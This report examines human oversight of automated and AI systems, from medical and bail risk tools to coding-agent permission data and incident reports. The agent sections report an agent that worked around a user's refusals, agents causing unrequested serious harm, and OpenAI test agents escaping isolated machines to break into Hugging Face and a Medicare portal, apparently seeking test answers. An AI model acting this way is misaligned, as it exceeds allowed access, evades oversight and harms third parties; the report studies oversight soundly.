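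The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the decline was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to HMP Global Learning Network. Marcin Romańczyk, who led the work, was surprised by the result and suspected that over-reliance on AI was partly responsible, Fortune reported (Rogelberg, 2025).

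The lower detection rate may not reflect a loss of skill. The study was observational and compared two periods, so other changes in the clinics could have contributed. The patients may also have differed between the periods. The researchers adjusted for age and sex and still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were about 31 per cent lower after exposure to AI, but they could not adjust for every difference.

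However, a hidden difference between the patients would have to be large to explain the whole decline. Suppose some unrecorded risk factor predicted adenomas as strongly as being 60 or older did in this study, with doctors finding them in 35 per cent of patients who had the factor and 13 per cent of those who did not. To produce the whole decline, the share of patients with the factor would have had to fall from 70 to 43 per cent.

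The stronger objection is that "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Three months is a short time to lose a skill, but long enough for doctors to get used to waiting for a marker to appear on the screen. The researchers conclude that AI may have a negative effect on doctors' behaviour, which fits either explanation. If the cause is habit, detection should recover soon after doctors stop using AI, whereas lost skill would require retraining.

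*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a single-centre study, however, finds a "reassuring signal" in that centre's experience with the same kind of tool. The Polish study also does not show that patients as a whole did worse, because it leaves out colonoscopies done with the AI on. It does suggest that a clinic should test its doctors without AI from time to time if it expects them to catch what the AI misses.

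### Screening and prescribing without a clinician

Some medical software already works with no clinician in the loop. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and decides whether the patient needs to see an eye specialist, without a doctor having to interpret the image. Missed cases get much less checking than unnecessary referrals, which a specialist will discover. A patient whom the software wrongly clears may not find out until the next screening.

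In December 2025 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions, so the software's decisions lead directly to treatment. The pilot covers 192 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The system checks the patient's prescription history, asks clinical questions and sends approved renewals to a pharmacy. It refers uncertain cases to a human clinician.

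The plan is to start with a doctor in the loop and then take the doctor out, but published accounts of the steps differ:

- Medical Economics (2026) reports that physicians must review the first 250 decisions in each class of drug before the system handles that class alone.
- Stanford Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes real-time review for the first 250 patients and retrospective review for the next 1,000.
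- HLTH (2026), a health-industry outlet, describes review of the first 250 refills, then a 10 per cent sample, and finally random audits.

A total of 250 reviews would average little more than one for each of the 192 drugs. Even 250 reviews per class would reliably reveal only common faults. If the physicians found no errors in those 250 and missed none, the state could be 95 per cent confident that the error rate was below about 1.2 per cent. But a fault that affects one renewal in 1,000 has only a 22 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 250 cases. Another 1,000 retrospective reviews would raise that to 71 per cent, but by then the patients might already have taken the wrong drug.

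In July, doctors were still reviewing every refill order in the pilot, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), although the company expected to move to full automation soon. The pilot had therefore produced no evidence by then about how renewals turn out without a doctor's review. Fortune (2026) had described it at launch as giving an AI clinical authority without human oversight.

Doctronic claims that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99 per cent of the time (Deseret News, 2026). This is weak evidence of safety. If doctors approve 99 out of 100 renewal requests, software that approved every request would match them just as often and catch none of the dangerous ones. The share of unsuitable renewals that the system refuses or refers would be a more useful measure.

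A physician who has the same incomplete history as the software will miss the same things. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy examined in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether to make the pilot conditional on access to the health record held by the patient's regular provider. The Inquirer reported that none of the five AI specialists on the board overseeing the program was a doctor. Once full review ends, whoever checks samples of the system's renewals will need medical knowledge to judge whether they are sound.

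### Judges with and without a risk score

American courts have tested algorithms that advise on a decision but leave it to a human. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judicial officer decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a written promise to return or to require cash bail. From 2017 to 2019, researchers there tested the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and eight facts about charges and criminal history to score the risk that someone will miss court or commit a new crime. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation that the judicial officer can ignore.

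*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that a court employee numbered the cases as they arrived, and the judge saw the score only in even-numbered cases. The judge always had a police affidavit about the incident, and sometimes heard from the defence lawyer about the person's job and family.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses 1,891 first arrests from the trial. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trial with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the judge and the recommendation disagreed.

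| | Dane County, score hidden | Dane County, score shown | Utah, score hidden | Utah, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge harsher than the recommendation | 9.4 | 7.4 | 52.7 | 46.1 |
| Judge more lenient than the recommendation | 20.7 | 17.1 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| All disagreements | 30.1 | 24.5 | 57.7 | 51.7 |

Seeing the score reduced disagreement by about six percentage points in both places, but the judges clearly still made their own decisions. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge saw a recommendation for cash bail in 335 cases and released the person without it in 162 of them. That judge was mostly more lenient than the recommendation, while the Utah judges were much harsher.

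Researchers lack some of the data needed to tell whether the judge's decisions were better than the machine's, because when the judge sets bail, nobody learns how that person would have behaved if released without it. Randomly assigning whether the judge sees the score solves part of the problem, because the share of people who would behave well if released is then about the same in both groups. If more of these people go free in one group, fewer of them must have faced unnecessary bail in that group. Researchers can therefore measure the difference in errors between the groups without knowing the total in either.

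Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the judge the score didn't make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate. Following the score automatically would have been worse, mainly because more people would have had bail imposed on them unnecessarily. For violent crime, the judge was the better choice if an unnecessary bail order counted at least 35 per cent as heavily as a release followed by a violent offence. Llama 3, an older open language model, was also harsher and less accurate than the judge. But it received only the inputs to the score, not the affidavit or anything the defence lawyer said, so the comparison doesn't show how a current model would do with the whole file.

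These are interim results, and *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) notes that all the cases came from a single judge. In the final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found that the score changed some decisions but no outcomes. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, release without bail fell from 58 to 45 per cent when the judge could see the score. But among all arrested people, 28 per cent went on to a new offence when the judge had the score and 27 per cent when the judge did not.

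Danser and colleagues think that the score was poor at separating high-risk from low-risk people and that bail made little difference. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of people would offend or miss court if released on a promise but not if they had to pay bail. For the other 95 per cent, setting bail would not have prevented an offence or a missed court date, even if the judge had a perfect prediction.

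Imai and colleagues conclude more generally that a risk score predicts what a person will do if released, but a judge needs to know what bail would change. Someone who would offend with or without bail gets a high score, even though setting bail would only add to the harm. The score is a proxy objective, so a judge who overrides it in such a case is not necessarily making a mistake.

People can also use discretion unfairly. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, summarise Alex Albright's study of Kentucky, where the gap in incarceration between Black and white defendants widened after judges began to receive risk scores. Albright traced this to judges in whiter counties following the recommendations more often, and to judges overriding low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

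The first pattern can widen the gap even if each judge treats everyone in their own court alike. Suppose judges in a mostly white county follow 80 per cent of recommendations for release, and those in a county with more Black residents follow 60 per cent. White defendants then benefit more overall, and reviewing one judge's decisions would not reveal this. The second pattern might partly reflect facts in the files that the score leaves out, so it is a reason to investigate the overrides but does not prove bias on its own.

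### Call screeners with the wrong score

A correctly calculated bail score can still be wrong about a person. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, a software fault caused child welfare scores to be miscalculated. This gave De-Arteaga and colleagues a rare chance to study how trained staff respond to bad advice about real children.

Staff at the county's child welfare hotline decide whether to send an investigator after a report of abuse or neglect. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, which software calculates from public records. If the part of the score that predicts a child's removal from home is 18 or more, the screen shows a "mandatory" label and the default is to send an investigator. The worker is still in the loop, but needs a supervisor's approval not to send one.

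The fault made some database queries return zeros instead of real values. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding those the law required the county to investigate.

The workers did use the tool. The county investigated about 45 per cent of reports both before and after it adopted the tool, but the share rose from 58 to 71 per cent among reports whose correct score would have made investigation mandatory. But when the displayed score was too low, workers often investigated anyway. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose risk was understated and around 30 per cent of the others. Reports that should have carried the mandatory label were about equally likely to be investigated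 whatever score the screen showed, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

The investigators' findings support the workers' judgement. In that same range of displayed scores, the county opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score was too low, compared with 15 per cent of the rest. So the workers weren't simply investigating more families out of caution.

They were less successful when the score was too high. They still sent 57 per cent of the reports that wrongly carried the mandatory label for investigation, compared with 66 per cent of all reports with the label. Below the highest scores, overstated risk made little difference to their decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a study that found the opposite tendency in Maryland judges, who discounted sentencing recommendations that were mistakenly high but followed mistakenly low ones for violent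 offences. A reviewer may catch one kind of error much better than the other, which a single detection rate would hide.

Several features of the job help explain why these workers did better than most people in the laboratory. They heard the call, which the software could not, and they could open the original records, which still showed the correct values that the fault had turned into zeros. They had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed. The students in the flight experiments also had reliable gauges, but they were busy with other tasks.

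De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that workers saw only a number, with no explanation. A list of the reasons behind the score might have helped them notice the fault, but it might also have persuaded them not to check the records. The score was one factor among several, so the county never expected workers to follow it in every case. These conditions made it natural for workers to form a judgement first and treat the score as a second opinion.

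The results differ from those in the laboratory partly because De-Arteaga and colleagues measured success by comparing average investigation rates. A worker who never looked at the score would have passed this test easily, and one who investigated a family because of an alarming call may never have noticed that the score was wrong. Many of the errors were also small. The 60 per cent investigation rate therefore does not measure how often workers detected errors. Nobody assigned the faulty scores at random, so the affected families may also have differed in other ways.

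The result also came from workers who had done the job without the machine. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after its introduction would do as well. Bainbridge raised the same worry about later generations of plant operators, and the Polish study raises it about doctors.

The workers compensated for the fault in many individual cases, but this did not reveal it. A worker who overrode a low score knew only that the family seemed to be at greater risk than the score indicated, which is normal with any imperfect prediction. Finding the fault required recalculating the scores from the records and comparing them with the scores shown on screen. The county could have done this routinely with a small sample, starting in the first week.

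## Usage records and interviews from people who supervise AI agents

Hotline workers in Allegheny County had to make a decision about every report, whereas people who use AI agents can choose how much to check. The companies that run the agents can record these choices, and such records cover far more decisions than any trial. They show when someone approved an action or interrupted the agent, but seldom whether that was the right decision.

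### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares newer and more experienced users of the coding agent Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval roughly 20 per cent of the time, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

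Anthropic concludes that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. A user who approves each step can refuse a bad one, so she rarely needs to interrupt, but once she lets the agent run, she has to stop it herself. She has then moved from in the loop to on the loop, provided she is watching. Watching is easy during the median turn, which lasts about 45 seconds. But by early January 2026, one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people watch a screen for that long.

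These trends have other possible explanations. Manual approval was the default, so some new users may have taken a while to change the setting. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more input. The comparison also covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025. Anthropic published the results five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have worked differently from the start.

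Users interrupt agents for several reasons, and not always because they caught an error. In 32 per cent of interruptions, users supplied missing technical information or corrections. In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. In another 14 per cent, users already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

Anthropic also examined agents that its customers had built on its models. It estimated that a person was involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but 67 per cent on complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the actions sometimes wrongly labelled them as involving a person. About 0.8 per cent of actions appeared irreversible.

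### When the agent stops to ask

Claude Code also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It offered the user a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of these stops, asked for clarification of a vague or incomplete request in 13 per cent, and sought approval before acting in 11 per cent.

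This is a form of deferral, and it works only if the agent recognises that it is unsure. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. An agent that has confidently misunderstood a task has no reason to ask. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. The most common reason for stepping in, given by 65 per cent, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction.

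### Prompts, plans and blanket permissions

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents. A plan gives users more to disagree with because it describes a whole approach in ordinary language before the work starts, and they may reject it just to ask for a change. A permission prompt is often for a routine step in a plan the user has already accepted. The low rejection rate for prompts could therefore reflect good plans as well as inattentive users.

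Users also see prompts only for commands they haven't allowed in advance. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic says that 5 per cent allowed any shell command, and another 43 per cent had rules for programs such as Python that allow nearly as much, since the agent can write and run any Python code. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. Without an automated check, then, many users would in practice have had no check.

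### Serious harm in flagged sessions

In May and June 2026, Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode, where a classifier checks actions in place of the user.

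These figures don't show that auto mode prevents harm, because users chose their own mode. Someone worried about changing a live database may switch to manual approval first. Manual sessions would then include more opportunities for serious harm, even if manual approval made each session safer. Cautious people may also prefer manual approval and give the agent safer work, which could bias the comparison in the opposite direction.

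Looking only at flagged sessions creates a separate problem. The table shows an invented case in which both modes are equally safe but the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Sessions with serious unrequested harm, all flagged | 63 | 63 |
| Total sessions flagged | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Share of flagged sessions with such harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |

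In the invented case, the percentages match Anthropic's exactly, even though serious harm is equally common in both modes. A fair test would change the default for a random half of accounts, then compare harm between the two halves in random samples of all their sessions. The same objection applies to Anthropic's finding that business users of auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes, because the most productive teams may have adopted it first.

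### The new default and its fallback

Anthropic announced that from August 14 new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would run in auto mode unless the user had chosen another default. In October it said it would extend the change to most Claude apps. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, or ends the process if the agent is running without a user interface.

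The classifier's error rates help explain what this fallback can do. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers gave no false-alarm rate for the classifier, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own employees. At that rate, a session of 1,000 actions would contain about four mistaken blocks. Unless mistakes cluster, 20 blocks would usually mean that the agent kept trying things it shouldn't.

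But the fallback responds only to blocks. If the classifier allows a dangerous action, no person sees it beforehand and it doesn't count towards the limit. The earlier version missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the change's history. She knows what she meant, so asking her whether she agreed to that would be more useful than asking her to approve another routine command.

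Auto mode can leave a person on the loop or off it. Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, uses it to run research agents overnight. Engineers who are asleep during a run are off the loop for every command the agent runs, and engineers review the finished code in the morning.

### Careful with code, less careful with commands

A morning review of the code can miss actions that leave no trace in it, such as running a command that deletes data elsewhere or reading a file that exposes a password. Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type this way, compared with 67 per cent of the other developers. That difference could easily be due to chance.

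Often approving at least one type of action without close review is an easy threshold to meet, and approving a familiar command at a glance can be reasonable. For individual types, the share of developers who often did this ranged from 21 per cent for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36 per cent for using the internet or outside tools. Knowing the risks didn't seem to make developers careful. Of those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70 per cent often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the rest. The survey can't show whether the knowledge or the habit came first.

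Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who delegate more make up for lax approval with other protections. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to review fewer of the requests they did receive, and were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. However, 57 per cent of all respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Wu and colleagues hypothesise that people who watch more closely also read prompts less closely, but leave this for future studies to test.

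*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent skimmed them and 20.6 per cent approved them by default. A third had become less careful over time, but 76.6 per cent looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Most (69.2 per cent) interrupted or redirected agents, which fits the pattern in Anthropic's records. Surveys like this depend on what people remember and are willing to admit, so the true level of attention may be lower.

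One interviewee refused several requests from an agent that was supposed to ask for permission. The agent eventually stopped asking and carried on, apparently by another route, and he couldn't tell whether it was still respecting his limits. Claude Code's agents also look for alternatives after being blocked. This helps if the user objected only to one command, but not if she objected to its purpose. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users specify which of the two they are rejecting.

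Developers have other ways to supervise an agent besides approving and interrupting. In interviews for a paper at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recounts that experienced developers in those interviews treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Rejecting 39 per cent of plans therefore offers limited protection if nobody checks whether the agent follows the accepted ones.

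Limits set in advance can fail too. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules people wrote beforehand stopped fewer overreaching actions than approving each action or leaving the decision to an automated reviewer did. A person had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

### Commands whose effects nobody can see

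Even someone who reads a command carefully can't always tell what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing file access. Of these, 158 described actual harm and the rest described demonstrated attacks or software weaknesses. Human review was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the effects clear. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

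People post about lost files more readily than about a prompt that saved them, so these reports can't show how often either arrangement leads to harm. They are better evidence of how harm unfolds. Nobody could fully repair the damage in 40 per cent of the cases where the outcome was known. In 68 per cent of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as though nothing had happened instead of stopping to ask about the damage.

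Zhong and colleagues propose showing people the effects of an agent's commands instead of the commands themselves. Their system, YoloFS, holds the agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them, and lets the agent inspect and undo what each command did. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer requests to the user.

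This lets a person review the actual changes once instead of guessing about many commands. It can't undo a password leak, so the system still has to ask before an agent reads sensitive files. Many developers want something similar. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, 59 per cent of the answers were about tighter limits, a clearer view of what the agent does or a way to undo its actions.

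### Reviewing conversations afterwards

Some supervisors see an AI's work only after it has taken effect. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The tutors read anonymous conversations between an AI assistant and 159 students, and each commented on at least five a week. If every student had one conversation a week and no two tutors read the same one, this minimum would cover about a quarter of the conversations.

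The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their comments made any difference. The researchers used the comments to change the assistant's instructions only once, after two months. Between the fifth and ninth weeks, only one tutor reported a growing sense of mastery.

The researchers then changed the interface so that tutors could, among other things, choose which conversations to review and share interesting ones with each other. Mastery ratings rose for all but one tutor, and several said that sharing gave them a sense of community. But all but one rated their connection with other people the same as before or lower, and doubts remained about whether their comments mattered. The study had only eight tutors and no comparison group, so it can't show how much the new interface contributed. The ratings measure how the work felt, not how many of the assistant's bad answers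 the tutors caught.

Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can't make up for a missing link between a supervisor's comments and the system's behaviour. Wilson and colleagues found that many systems described as having a human in the loop lack this link. Without it, the tutors collected evidence about the assistant but had little power to correct it.

### Does using agents wear down the skill to supervise them?

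Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They extend Bainbridge's argument about plant operators to people who supervise agents: the more work the agent does, the less prepared its supervisor is when the agent fails. They add that training could make the agent worse too. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of success, approvals from tired users reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make careful review even less likely.

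Their position paper reports no new experiment. Much of its evidence on lost skills comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, and its evidence on coding agents is largely interviews and personal accounts. The Polish colonoscopy study had already shown that a lost skill is hard to tell from a new habit.

Anthropic's records seem to contradict the argument. Experienced users interrupt nearly twice as often, whereas they would interrupt less if experience simply made people passive. This is good evidence that they haven't stopped supervising, but much weaker evidence of how well they supervise, because the records don't show how many errors they missed.

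Suppose an agent goes wrong in 10 per cent of a new user's turns, and she interrupts in half of those, or 5 per cent of all turns. An experienced user gives it harder tasks, so it goes wrong in 20 per cent of turns, and she interrupts in 9 per cent of all turns. The experienced user interrupts almost twice as often but catches a smaller share of the errors, 45 per cent instead of 50.

Changes over time are just as ambiguous. Interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A better agent needs less correction, so the fall doesn't show that people became less vigilant. Five months may also be too short for a professional skill to fade, although Anthropic says people who use Claude Code now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

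As users gain experience, they may also get better at keeping an agent on task, and so interrupt it more often, without getting better at spotting dangerous commands. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers were nearly twice as likely to step in because the agent had misunderstood the task as because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for users to judge, whereas users are expected to authorise an agent's actions as it works. This makes adapting harder but not impossible, and the rise in interruptions may be an early sign that people are adapting.

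An employer could test whether skills are fading by planting errors in an agent's work and comparing how many of them new and experienced users catch on the same tasks. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors, along with regular practice at doing the work without AI. They also warn that tracking how well people supervise is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff performance.

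## Accident and incident reports

Accident investigators collect logs, messages and testimony to work out who knew what, and when, so an inquiry can show whether someone stepped in at the right moment. Usage records seldom show this. The table covers four older cases and two from 2026. People had to supervise automated decisions in all six, though Robodebt and Knight Capital's trading software involved no AI in the modern sense.

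| Case | Where people stood | Time to act | When someone noticed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile battery, March 2003 | In the loop: the crew decided to fire | About a minute | After the missile hit | Two British airmen died |
| Knight Capital, August 2012 | On the loop: staff could disconnect the system | About 45 minutes of trading | When the market opened, though they didn't know the cause | More than $460 million lost |
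| Uber test car, March 2018 | On the loop: an operator sat at the wheel | 5.6 seconds from the car's first detection, 0.2 from its alert | The operator looked up about a second before impact | One pedestrian died |
| Robodebt, 2015 to 2019 | Off the loop for most debts | More than four years | Government lawyers objected before it began | About A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Off the loop for single actions, though staff could stop the tests | About six weeks from the first warning to the break-in | OpenAI: eight days after the break-in began | Agents took credentials and some internal data |
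| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Nobody at OpenAI knew | None before August | About two months later | An agent got into a government health portal |

These cases involve three kinds of failure: nobody was watching, a person was there but couldn't act in time, or people raised the alarm and nothing happened. Several cases involve more than one.

### Nobody was watching

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover welfare overpayments. Software took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income she had reported to the welfare agency. But benefits depended on what she actually earned in each fortnight. If she earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits in the second half, the software would attribute A$1,000 to every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing,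 and calculate that she owed money.

Officials had previously investigated such mismatches, for instance by getting payslips from an employer. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt, often with payslips that were years old. In 2023, a Royal Commission concluded that the scheme was neither fair nor legal. By then a court had found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The commission also heard from two mothers whose sons had taken their own lives after receiving debt notices.

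Either kind of supervision could have exposed this fault. An official with the payslips could have seen that a particular debt was wrong, and a lawyer who read the rule could have seen that it would produce wrong debts in general. The scheme removed most of the checks by officials and, as the commission's evidence showed, went ahead despite the legal check.

OpenAI's accident in July 2026 began with tests of how well its models could hack, run on computers the company had tried to isolate from the internet. Some of the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to look for answers to the test. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign that the agents tampered with the models and datasets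 it offers to the public.

OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning and look for misconduct. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the monitors covered many of its training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not these tests. The company had also left off the safeguards it applies to its public products, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. That is a good reason to switch off a filter that refuses dangerous requests, since the filter would spoil the measurement, but a poor reason to do without a monitor, which can watch a test without interfering in it.

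Isolating the computers was a form of anticipatory control. Such limits can be strong enough that nobody needs to review each action, but people still have to find out when a limit fails.

The Medicare case took longer to come to light. In June, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August and reported it in September. The company had begun investigating its agents' conduct on July 19, so for some time it was looking into a later intrusion without knowing about this one.

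### Too little time to act

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks incoming missiles and aircraft, classifies them and can fire automatically. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery's computer classified a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait as a missile heading for the battery. The crew got no reply to their electronic identification request and fired, killing both airmen. A British board of inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide and lacked the communications links that would have shown them more of the air traffic. Eleven days later another Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy jet.

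The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado were in the loop, and they used the minute they had to confirm the system's warning. Both the warning and the lack of a reply from the aircraft came through their own equipment, so more time alone might not have helped them, but a call to someone who knew where the Tornado was would have. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot operators had been trained to trust the software. Such training encourages automation bias. The Board recommended giving operators more control over what the system does.

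In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's operator had only seconds to respond. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

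| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | The car detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The car keeps changing its classification and fails to predict her path |
| 1.2 | The car recognises an emergency and holds off braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
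| 0.2 | The car sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the wheel |

Uber had added the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the car didn't alert her. The car was not designed to brake hard if that would only soften an unavoidable crash. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking.

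The NTSB found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The police's estimate of how hard the car could brake on that road implies that it needed about 21 metres to stop from 44 miles an hour, a distance it covered in 1.1 seconds at that speed. The pedestrian becomes visible on the car's video about two seconds before impact, and investigators who visited the site at night could see considerably better than the camera. A person watching the road would therefore have had at least 0.9 seconds to start braking and still stop in time.

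Earlier on the same trip, the operator took control three seconds after the system alerted her that it was disengaging. A three-second response would have come too late in the emergency, even if the car had warned her the moment it recognised the danger. She therefore had to watch constantly, on a route that Uber's cars had already driven about 50,000 times. The vigilance experiments suggest that few people would do that well for long.

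Uber had originally put two people in each car but removed the second. It had a camera pointing at the operator but rarely reviewed the recordings. On the fatal trip, the operator spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards her phone, so even a short sample of that video would probably have revealed the problem. Afterwards, Uber put the second person back, began to monitor operators' attention as they drove and made Volvo's emergency braking available again.

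On August 1, 2012, a trading program at Knight Capital, a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares, malfunctioned because a technician had failed to update one of its eight servers. The program splits customers' orders into smaller ones, and obsolete code on that server kept placing orders after it had bought or sold all the shares the customer wanted. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades. This happened in 45 minutes, at a rate of about 1,500 trades a second, far too fast for anyone to approve each one.

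Almost as soon as the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that would stop trading. Their monitoring screen gave no alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also mixed trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the trades had come from.

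Technicians then looked for the fault while the program kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which made those servers malfunction in the same way. Bainbridge described how hard it is to take over from a failed machine, and Knight's staff had to do so without a written procedure for when to disconnect a system. One of the firm's trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they hit a limit on profits or losses. With a similar stop on the order program, people would not have had to diagnose the fault before acting.

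### Warnings that changed nothing

Knight could also have caught the fault before the market opened. Between 8:01 that morning and the start of trading at 9:30, its systems sent staff 97 e-mails that named the obsolete code. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The SEC (2013) concluded that building them into Knight's monitoring could have prevented the accident. The firm later settled the SEC's charges by agreeing to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

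A smaller accident had also given Knight a reason to review its controls. In October 2011 the firm mistakenly used test data to quote prices when trading opened, and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed the system involved but did not check whether other systems could also send mistaken orders.

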